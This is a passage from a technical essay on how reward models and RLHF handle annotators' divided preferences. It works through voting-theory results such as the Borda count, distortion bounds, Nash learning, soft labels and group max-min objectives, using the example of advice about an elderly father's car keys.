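Errors in the responses contributed to at most a quarter of the disagreements, so treating minority labels as mistakes would usually be wrong. Most of the disagreement was about style, or about prompts that people understood differently, rather than about values. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", and annotators disagreed on whether the model should talk about being a database or behave like one. A clarifying question from the model would settle that. Someone who prefers a 53-word answer about gold and silver necklaces to a 356-word one has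 a real preference about style, but it doesn't raise a moral question.

Values probably matter most in disputes about safety and refusals, such as whether to list "acceptable ways to physically discipline your pet". In HelpSteer2, the only such cause was disagreement over whether to answer or refuse, at 4%. This partly reflects the prompts' topics. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which often provoke refusals. A dataset full of questions like the one about the car keys would give a very different table.

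The table also depends on how the researchers read the texts, because they did not ask the annotators for their reasons. Three researchers labelled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate (kappa of about 0.59). If the autonomy-first response were three times as long as the safety-first one, a researcher would probably attribute the disagreement to length, even if the annotator who chose the longer response did so for the father's sake.

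### How decisively a reward model scores divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a reward model's output reflects disagreement among annotators. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each dataset with the Bradley-Terry loss, using the majority label for every pair. For each new pair, they then recorded the probability the model gave to the response it scored higher.

On MultiPref, the model was just as decisive when annotators disagreed. The average was 0.798 for diverging pairs and 0.786 for pairs on which no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. It was higher still, at 0.820, on the 74 pairs where annotators had strongly preferred opposite responses. On HelpSteer2, the model was slightly less decisive on diverging pairs, at 0.722 against 0.751. But a small gap between scores did not reliably indicate disagreement in either dataset.

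The researchers tested this using AUROC, which here is the chance that a strongly divided pair has a smaller score gap than a pair without such division. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the majority-trained models had an AUROC of 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2.

Training on majority labels could explain why a reward model fails to distinguish pairs annotators agree on from pairs they don't, since a 3–1 vote and a 4–0 vote produce the same label. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained on every annotator's label separately. On MultiPref this lowered the model's average confidence, but to nearly the same level for agreed pairs (0.669) and diverging ones (0.663), so it still didn't distinguish between them. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response did so better, with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref.

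Language models used as judges were similarly decisive. With a standard judging prompt, they picked a clear winner in 73.8% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and 73.1% of the pairs where annotators agreed. WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge, also includes prompts likely to divide people. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge favoured compliance every time. The benchmark would therefore penalise a model for refusing these requests, even if its developer had trained it to refuse whenever people are divided.

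### What a forced choice hides

A label that favours the safety-first response could come from someone who finds the other irresponsible or from someone who finds both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. They collected posts and podcasts from Malaysian websites and used the recurring topics to generate prompts about language, religion, work and government. Three language models each answered every prompt, and participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt.

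For 85 of the 107 prompts, or 79%, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to a majority. Participants accepted more than one response in 70% of cases and rejected all three in only 2%. One of the paper's examples is about when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and it formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. If annotators had to choose between the two dates, their choices would produce a winner even if every annotator accepted both.

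Chua and colleagues argue that forced choices can thus create the agreement that developers then take for granted. Their argument is convincing about which responses participants find acceptable. But participants can accept both responses and still prefer one, so the study does not show that they had no preference. Chua and colleagues also compare their results with a procedure that keeps only the most accepted response. A reward model instead scores every response and could in principle give two acceptable ones nearly the same score, but they did not train one to test this.

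The 79% is also weaker evidence of consensus than it sounds. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. Suppose that each of them had accepted responses at random at this rate, without regard to what they said. The chance that at least two of three people accept a given response is then

$$3(0.65)^2(0.35) + (0.65)^3 \approx 0.72$$

and the chance that this happens for at least two of the three responses is

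$$3(0.72)^2(0.28) + (0.72)^3 \approx 0.81$$

The unrounded figures give about 80%, almost exactly what the study found. So the headline figure follows from how readily people accepted responses, and does not show that they accepted the same ones for shared reasons.

Anticipating the objection that some participants accepted almost anything, Chua and colleagues point out that between 71% and 100% of each person's acceptances went to responses with majority support, and that this share was no lower for people who accepted more. But each acceptance supplies one of the two votes needed for a majority. If participants had accepted responses at random at the same overall rate, 88% of acceptances would have gone to majority-supported responses.

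The responses may have been easy to accept, too. The researchers had instructed one model to agree with the position in the prompt, one to disagree and one to stay balanced, but all three often gave cautious answers on sensitive topics. A participant who accepts three hedged answers about religion in the workplace may not have accepted three competing values. The original car-key responses clearly differ in values, and fewer people might accept both.

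Three raters per prompt can reveal a dispute that a single label would hide, but they can't measure how large each side is. If 40% of a population finds a response acceptable, it will still win a majority among three random raters 35% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset with 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and with 25 raters the chance of such a false majority falls to about 15%. The counts still would not show whether the people who rejected a response had misread it, had understood the question differently or had objected to its values. The written reasons that Chua and colleagues collected are more useful for telling these apart, and so is asking some of the same people again a few days later.

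## What pooling divided labels does to the score

Call the safety-first response A and the autonomy-first response B, and suppose that 70 of 100 annotators choose A. If $d$ is A's score minus B's, the average loss over the 100 labels is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(d) - 0.3\log\sigma(-d)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(d) - 0.7$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labels, 0.7, which happens at a gap of $d = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. If a reward model is trained on all 100 labels, the size of the gap therefore reflects how the labels were split.

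Many developers merge the labels by majority vote before training. As with the filtered labels in Skywork-Reward-V2, nothing in the data then stops the score gap from growing, so its size depends on when training stops and how training on other pairs changes the shared parameters. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this drift towards a probability of 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a penalty to stop it. The drift may also help explain why majority-trained models score divided pairs as decisively as agreed ones.

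Policy training then magnifies the gap. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives a formula for the ideal case, in which training multiplies the odds of A by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of labels that favor A. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise about 4,800-fold. If a majority vote replaces the individual labels, $\alpha$ becomes 1 and the increase has no upper limit.

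An even split between two firm camps gives a score gap of zero, and so does general indifference. The two cases can't be distinguished with one label per person, although a compromise might be worth a lot in the first and nothing in the second. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports proofs that two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of views, under some conditions on how preferences are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotator and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The two results are probably more compatible than they seem, because a ranking of three is a set of comparisons known to come from one person. Pooled datasets usually discard the record of which comparisons came from the same person.

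### Why the fit amounts to a Borda count

With more than two responses to a prompt, the scores have to fit many splits among annotators at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ in ways the model has no access to, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule. In this setting, a response's Borda count is the share of its comparisons that it wins.

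The proof is short. Give every response its own free score, assume unlimited data, and set the slope of the loss to zero for response $y$. This gives

$$\underbrace{\text{average over } z \text{ of } \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)}_{\text{predicted share of wins}} \;=\; \underbrace{\text{average over } z \text{ of } P(y \succ z)}_{\text{actual share of wins}}$$

where $z$ runs over the responses that $y$ might meet. The left side rises with $r(y)$, so a response with a larger share of wins must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

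A response's rank therefore depends on its opponents. Add a response C, which tells the daughter to report her father to the licensing authority. Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats C in 65%, and B beats C in 70%. Now suppose the model that generated the candidates was fond of C and wrote it three times in slightly different words:

| Candidates | A's share of wins | B's share of wins | Ranked first |
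|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | (0.55 + 0.65)/2 = 0.600 | (0.45 + 0.70)/2 = 0.575 | A |
| A, B and three versions of C | (0.55 + 3 × 0.65)/4 = 0.625 | (0.45 + 3 × 0.70)/4 = 0.638 | B |

B overtakes A even though nobody's preferences have changed, because B does slightly better than A against C, and versions of C now make up three quarters of the responses that each is compared with. This matters for language models because they readily produce paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents, so that three near-copies share roughly the weight of one. Someone then has to define when two responses are close, which is more than a technical decision for value-laden advice.

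Majority voting before training turns every comparison into a win or a loss, so the fit instead ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats every other response, so it comes first however many copies of C there are. However, this method counts a 55% win the same as a 95% win.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the second row of the table, an annotator who favours A can lower B's share by claiming to prefer C to B. If 2 annotators in 100 do this, B's share falls to 0.623 and A leads again. Paid annotators have little motive to do this, but members of a campaign group rating a public chatbot might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that one rule that removes this incentive, though unattractive, is to draw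 one participant at random and follow her preferences.

### What a Borda count does with strong preferences

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe the same rule another way. They replace each person's utility for a response, meaning how good it is for her on some numerical scale, with a percentile, which is the share of responses she likes less. The Borda count is the average of these percentiles. Even a response that would be a catastrophe for someone counts only as her last choice.

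One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, the US federal aid for low-income students. Poorer students need the information badly, so including it gives higher average utility. But answers without it win more comparisons because most users prefer them, so the reward model learns to score answers that mention the grants lower.

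The two rules often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they give the same ranking if people's deviations from the average utility are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under some mild conditions. That assumption would fit disagreement that is mostly random noise, but it fails in the Pell Grant case, where only one of the responses matters enormously to some people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons.

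They also tested this on real data from HH-RLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harm. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave all three models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, the harmlessness model in 3.7%, and the pooled model in 25.1%. They attribute the pooled model's result to the pooling, since a very helpful harmful answer can win enough comparisons on helpfulness to offset its losses on harmlessness. But pooling also improved judgements of helpfulness, on which the pooled model was 68.2% accurate and the harmlessness model, at 49.5%, was no better than chance. The pooled model therefore reflects a compromise between the two standards that no one explicitly chose.

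The Borda theorem describes an ideal case, but a real reward model computes every score with the same parameters. This can break even the basic guarantee that a response scores higher than another if every annotator prefers it. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2024 proof that this failure can occur in reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. It occurs when misordering the unanimous pair improves the fit to other comparisons that weigh more in the total loss. How often this happens in large models is unknown.

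### Two groups, one pair

A worked example shows what happens to strength of preference when there are only two responses. Suppose 60% of people care most about road safety and 40% about the father's independence, with these utilities:

| | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safety-first | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 |
| B, autonomy-first | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

B has the higher average because group 1 finds it tolerable, while group 2 finds A unacceptable. Whether the reward model ranks B first depends on how consistently people choose. Assume that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model of their own, with a parameter $\eta$ for how sharply they choose. (Papers call this a temperature or inverse temperature and often write it as $\beta$, which here already stands for the KL penalty.) The share of comparisons that A wins is

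$$P(A \succ B) = 0.6\,\sigma(0.4\,\eta) + 0.4\,\sigma(-\eta)$$

| $\eta$ | Group 1 chooses A | Group 2 chooses A | A's overall share | Fitted gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (noisy) | 59.9% | 26.9% | 46.7% | −0.13 |
| 10 (sharp) | 98.2% | 0.005% | 58.9% | +0.36 |

The reward model ranks B first, in line with average utility, when choices are noisy, but ranks A first when they are sharp. The ranking switches at an $\eta$ of about 3.8.

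Noise in the choices helps because how often people choose against a preference indicates how strong it is. At $\eta = 1$, people in group 1 have a mild preference and often choose against it, while those in group 2 have a strong preference and do so less often. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, where $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta) \approx \tfrac12 + \eta\,\Delta/4$ for a utility difference $\Delta$, so averaging the choices is almost the same as averaging the utilities. At $\eta = 10$, both groups are on the flat ends of the curve, so almost everyone chooses her favourite every time and the data mainly show how many people prefer each option, 60 to 40.

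Developers raise $\eta$ when they train annotators, have them check their work and discard inconsistent labels. This is plainly right for factual errors, but for a divided value judgement it can remove the only evidence of how much each side cares. I would not conclude that sloppy labelling is good, because the argument only works if people label less noisily when they care more. Someone who skims the responses and clicks at random is noisy however much she cares. $\eta$ must also be the same for everyone. If the people in group 2 are decisive by temperament, their consistency will look like strong feeling.

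Noisy choices aren't always enough, either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, consider a population in which 70% gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose $M$ units. With $\eta = 1$, the option wins just over half of all comparisons however large $M$ is, since 70% of people choose it 73% of the time. Aouad and colleagues also show, for linear utilities and normally distributed differences between responses, that the standard fit weights each person by the variance of her choices, so people whose choices are more certain count for less.

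### How bad it can get

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the lost utility using distortion, a concept from voting theory. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any policy could reach if the developer knew everyone's utilities by the average utility of the policy the method produces. In the two-group example with sharp choices and no KL penalty, the best policy always writes B and the trained one always writes A, so the ratio is 0.70/0.54, or 1.30. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations, assuming utilities between 0 and 1 and unlimited comparisons.

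The bounds rest on one quantity:

$$c(\eta) = \frac{\sigma'(0)}{\big(\sigma(\eta)-\tfrac12\big)/\eta} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The numerator of the first fraction is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is 1/4. The denominator is the curve's average slope between indifference and the largest possible difference in utility. So $c(\eta)$ measures how much the curve bends. It is 1.08 at $\eta = 1$, 5.0 at $\eta = 10$, and close to $\eta/2$ for large $\eta$.

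If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below $c(\eta)$. Reconstructing the proof's population for $\eta = 10$ gives about 4.8% of people who value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every comparison then splits 50–50, so the special response can't be identified from the data, although its average utility is five times that of any other.

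| Method | Without a KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most $c(\eta)^2$; at least $(1-o(1))\,\eta$ | At least $e^{\Omega(\eta)}$ |
| Nash learning from human feedback | $c(\eta)$ | $c(\eta)$ |

In the table, $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as $\eta$ grows, so RLHF's worst case is eventually at least about $\eta$, twice the unavoidable minimum. RLHF's upper bound grows with $\eta^2$ and is 25 at $\eta = 10$. The expression $e^{\Omega(\eta)}$ means that the distortion grows at least exponentially. DPO has the same bounds as RLHF in this analysis.

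The exponential result comes from a mismatch between how often responses appear in the training pairs and how often the starting model writes them. Suppose there are three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $\eta = 10$. Almost everyone values them at 0.1, 0 and 1, but 3 people in 10,000 value $b$ at 1 and the others at 0. Suppose also that $c$ appears in the training pairs 10,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$. Then the scores of $a$ and $b$ depend almost entirely on comparisons with $c$, which both nearly always lose. The minority gives $b$ enough extra wins to score higher than $a$. This does no harm if the policy can write $c$. But if the starting model writes $c$ so rarely that the KL limit keeps it out of reach, the policy has to choose between $a$ and $b$, and it picks $b$, whose average utility is over 300 times lower than $a$'s.

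Such a case is contrived, and Gölz and colleagues left open how well RLHF does when the training pairs come from the starting model itself. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, again including Haghtalab, has since answered this. It finds that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and not from RLHF as such. In what the paper calls a representative regime, the distortion is of order $\eta M$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $M$ is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the training pairs and its probability under the starting model. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is at most proportional to $\eta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant. The paper's lay summary calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

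The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Gölz and colleagues place no limit on the mismatch or the scores, while Oko and colleagues bound the mismatch and clip the rewards to keep scores within a fixed range. Both papers assume that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

It is harder to say whether real mismatches are moderate. Developers who sample pairs from the model they are about to train are close to the good case, while those who use a public reward model, as *Rufus-Air* did, are further from it. $M$ can also be large for long texts. If two models' probabilities differ by 10% per token in the same direction, the log ratio after 400 tokens is 38. That inflates the bound but needn't inflate the loss, since two wordings of the same advice are equally useful. I don't think anyone has measured distortion in a deployed model, which would require knowing people's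 utilities.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes training without the score. Developers train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then set up a game in which two policies each write a response, and a policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response to its opponent's. Training aims for the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery.

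The difference shows when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the three car-key responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A single score can't represent this cycle, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, as it would if everyone were indifferent. The equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that such mixing is unavoidable whenever no response is majority-preferred. A daughter who asks twice might be told on Monday to take the keys and on Tuesday to talk first.

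Nash learning meets the bound $c(\eta)$ because its policy must win at least half its comparisons with every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues convert that win rate into a statement about utilities in one step, so the factor of $c(\eta)$ that comes from the bend in the logistic curve enters their proof once. It enters their proof for the Borda count twice. Nash learning's guarantee also holds however the training pairs were drawn.

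This guarantee covers only the worst case, however, and does not help the two groups above. With only two responses, Nash learning is majority rule. With sharp choices, A beats B in 58.9% of comparisons, so the unrestricted equilibrium is to write A every time, and the ratio is 1.30, the same as for RLHF.

### Guarantees for groups, and a different loss

A bound on the population average can still allow a bad result for any particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to many groups at once. The groups may overlap, as "over 65" and "has children" do. The developer must name them in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. The algorithm keeps a separate distribution over responses for each group and serves each user a weighted mixture of her groups' distributions. After each comparison, it updates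 the distributions and weights for all of that user's groups. With enough data, every group's distortion is at most $c(\eta)$, measured against the best single distribution for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and measured utility directly from held-out ratings. The average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Picking a coffee at random scored 1.12, so most of the advantage over Nash learning came from not leaving some groups worse off than they would be without training. In a second study, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" under 16 personas,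 and the corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36. Neither study involved a contested value, and the researchers had seen some of the coffee data before they chose the groups.

If the developer of the car-keys assistant knew each user's group, giving A to group 1 and B to group 2 would raise average utility from 0.70 to 0.94. If the question were about coffee, that gain would be reason enough to do it. But advice to a daughter about her 84-year-old father's driving also affects him and everyone else on the road, and their interests don't depend on which group she belongs to.

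Aouad and colleagues keep a single score for everybody and change the loss. Their sign estimator rewards the model for giving the higher score to the response each annotator chose, with no extra reward for a wider gap. This ignores the size of each majority, but it still works if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for every person who values a response some amount more than average, another values it the same amount less. Strong feelings on the two sides then cancel, and the majority's choice is also the one with the higher average utility. The standard loss can still get the ranking wrong in that case, because it fits scores to percentages that no single score function can match.

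The two groups break this assumption. Relative to the average difference between A and B, group 1 leans towards A by 0.56 and group 2 leans towards B by 0.84. When choices are sharp, the sign estimator ranks A first, as does every other method so far that gives everyone the same answer.

Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people, each built from a real person's answers to about 500 questions, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how each would choose on 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average as the truth. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked the wrong way from about 12% to 8%. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method tolerates some violation of it. But people simulated by a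 language model may well be more alike than the real people are, and questions about helpfulness divide people less than questions about values. The method's theoretical error also shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about eight times the data.

### What average utility leaves out

All of these results assume that the goal is to maximize average utility. Aouad et al. and Wojtowicz et al. both justify this with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Roughly, if society's preferences obey the usual axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights or a common scale for comparing different people's utilities.

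The scale used for each person's utilities can decide which option wins. In the two-group example, B wins on average utility because group 2 gains 1.0 from it and group 1 loses only 0.4. If we instead rescale each person's utilities so that their better option counts as 1 and their worse one as 0, on the principle that everyone's stake should count equally, A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.4, so A wins. No comparison data can show which scale is right. Assuming the same $\eta$ for everyone implicitly chooses a scale, because it treats people who are equally consistent as having the same amount at stake.

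Choosing the option with the highest average utility doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If group 2's utilities change to 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B while group 1's stay the same, A now has the higher average, 0.62 to 0.50, but it leaves 40% of people at 0.2 when B would give everyone 0.5. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off would pick B. Halpern and colleagues mention a milder alternative, multiplying people's utilities instead of adding them, which favours more equal outcomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A Borda count limits how much any one person with extreme preferences can add to an option's score.

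Rights fit none of these formulas well, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would raise the total. If a competent adult is entitled to a say before his daughter takes his keys, he keeps that entitlement no matter how many annotators would rather skip that step. The closest approach in this literature comes from Wojtowicz and colleagues, who show how to maximise average utility subject to a cap on the harm to any individual or group, with protection of the worst-off person as a special case. Their method assumes that utilities are linear in known features and needs preferences for each person or group, which pooled labels don't provide.

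Even then, the cap protects only people whose utilities are in the calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that a policy trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit rule for combining those contractors' preferences, not society's. The gap is wider still in the car keys case, because neither the father nor the people he might hit labelled the pair.

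## Reward models that keep the disagreement

If 70 labels favour a safety-first response and 30 favour an autonomy-first one, a majority vote records only that the safety-first response won. Developers can instead give the reward model the 70–30 split, a range of scores for each response, separate scores for each group, or the values of the person asking. Each option keeps more information than the one before, but they all need data that most preference datasets lack.

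### Soft labels

A soft label is the share of annotators who chose a response. Training on soft labels is the same as training on every annotator's label separately, except for how much weight each pair gets, so the best score gap for a 70–30 split is again 0.85. With few annotators, the share is a rough estimate. Four people drawn at random from a population split 70–30 will all agree about a quarter of the time, and the pair will then look uncontested.

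*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the same pairs with soft labels and with majority labels. It tested both on PPE-P, a benchmark of human votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, using the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Predicting 50% for every pair would score 0.25. After training on MultiPref, the soft-label model scored 0.236 and the majority-label model 0.295. The majority-label model picked the preferred response 57% of the time, but it was so overconfident that its probabilities were worse than a constant 50%. After training on HelpSteer3, a larger dataset, the soft-label model again did better, at 0.267 against 0.285, but neither model beat the constant 50%.

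Most datasets have only one label per pair, so a reward model can't be trained on the share of annotators who prefer each response. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) estimated the disagreement by having Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with random sampling to mimic different annotators. If $k$ of the ten judgements favour one response, the margin is $m = |k-5|/5$, so a 7–3 split gives 0.4 and a unanimous one gives 1. The researchers subtracted the margin inside the loss, as Meta had done for Llama 2, so that training pushes the scores further apart when the judgements agree.

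They tested the result on 150 pairs, for which three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompt allowed several correct answers, the correlation between these estimates and the model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the other 44 it stayed at 0.80. The improvement is modest, and it was measured against three people's guesses about a population. The margin is also the same whichever response the language model favoured. If the human annotator chose the autonomy-first response and all ten synthetic judgements favoured the other one, the margin is 1, and training raises the autonomy-first response's score more than if the judgements had been split.

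### A score with a spread

Soft labels still can't distinguish indifference from a division between two firm camps. To separate these cases, a reward model can output two numbers for each response, a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ that describes how widely people's valuations vary. If the valuations follow a normal distribution, as in a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, the predicted share of people who prefer $A$ is

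$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Preference pairs alone can't determine both the means and the spreads. Suppose 76% of annotators prefer the safety-first response. A mean gap of 1 with a spread of 1 for each response predicts this share. So do a gap of 0.1 with spreads of 0.1, which would mean that almost everyone values the two responses about equally, and a gap of 5 with spreads of 5, which would mean that people differ enormously. Fang and colleagues prove that, in general, multiplying all means and spreads by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all means, leaves every predicted share unchanged. Since annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier can even differ between prompts. We therefore can't tell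 from the labels whether the car keys question divides people more than one about tax returns.

Their remedy is to add judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds, called anchors. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares of people who value a response above the lower threshold $\tau_1$ and the upper threshold $\tau_2$, and let $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$. Two equations then fix the two unknowns:

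$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

With thresholds at −1 for "acceptable" and +1 for "good", a response that 84% of people find at least acceptable and 16% find good has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2, because more people hold strong views in both directions.

Most preference datasets contain no such judgements, so the researchers had models supply them. A Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models scored every response, and cut-offs on those scores sorted the responses into bad, normal and good. The new reward model has one output for the mean and one for the spread, and it learns from the soft labels and these categories together. The researchers trained it on four datasets with several judgements per pair (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM), starting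 from Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the 3-billion-parameter model and HelpSteer3, the accuracies were:

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Single score, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, Skywork anchors | 82.7% | 63.0% |
| Mean and spread, DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | 79.9% | 61.4% |
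| Mean and spread, DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Adding a spread without anchors brought no gain, as expected from the theory. The gain from the anchors is harder to interpret, because they also contain the judgements of stronger models, which none of the baselines received. A single-score model trained on the same categories might have improved just as much. The anchors also didn't help in every test. After training on MultiPref, the plain soft-label model was right on 59.3% of the PPE-P pairs, compared with 58.2% for the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors.

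For contested values, the source of the anchors matters more than a few points of accuracy. The proof assumes that the categories reflect the same valuations as the pairwise choices, but here people made the choices and a model assigned the categories. If DeepSeek labels both car-key responses "normal" when people are sharply divided over them, the anchors will pull the estimated spread down. Having people assign the categories would solve that problem. But the formula would still treat how much someone values one response as unrelated to how much they value the other, and the people who most like the safety-first response may well like the autonomy-first one least.

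A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent two camps with nobody in between. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each possible rating its own probability, so the distribution can have several peaks. The chance that $A$ beats $B$ is then the chance that a rating drawn from $A$'s distribution is higher than one drawn from $B$'s. But preference pairs alone don't determine the shape of each distribution. Suppose a safety-first response beats an autonomy-first one 70–30. On a scale from 1 to 9, 70% of people might rate the safety-first response 9 and 30% rate it 1, while everyone rates the autonomy-first response 5. Or everyone might rate the safety-first response 5, while 70% rate the autonomy-first one 1 and 30% rate it 9. The paper also labels single responses good, normal or bad to tie the ratings to an absolute standard.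 It reports that its 32-billion-parameter model is 2.9 to 7.4 points more accurate than various public models on four general benchmarks, but accuracy on those benchmarks can't show whether the peaks correspond to real camps.

### Scores for groups

Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can train a separate reward model for each group. They then need a rule for combining the scores. Chakraborty and colleagues proposed the best-known one in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), which trains the policy to maximise the expected score of whichever group is worst off. Leaving out the KL penalty, the objective is

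$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]$$

In the earlier example, the 60% who care most about road safety value the safety-first response at 0.9 and the autonomy-first response at 0.5, while the other 40% value them at 0 and 1. If the policy writes the safety-first response with probability $p$, the expected value is $0.5 + 0.4p$ for the larger group and $1 - p$ for the smaller one. The lower of these is highest at $p \approx 0.36$, where both groups can expect 0.64. Always writing the autonomy-first response would give a higher average, 0.70, but would leave the larger group at 0.5. The max-min policy therefore gives up 0.06 of average value to protect the worse-off group, and under it about 36% of users, chosen at random, are told to take the keys.

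This rule compares the levels of different groups' scores, but preference pairs don't determine those levels. Adding 1 to both of the larger group's scores doesn't change the choices its reward model predicts. But the smaller group now always has the lower score, so the policy writes the autonomy-first response every time. Averaging avoids this problem, because adding a constant to one group's scores raises the average of every response equally. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group must first decide when two groups count as equally badly off.

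A rule for groups also captures little about people who disagree with their own group. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how far people in the same demographic group agreed on whether a response was toxic. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from only 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Smaller groups might agree more, but they contain fewer annotators. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn about testing only whether a model predicts the overall split. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option, a model that swaps the two groups' percentages still predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly.

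### Who rates, and how developers merge the ratings

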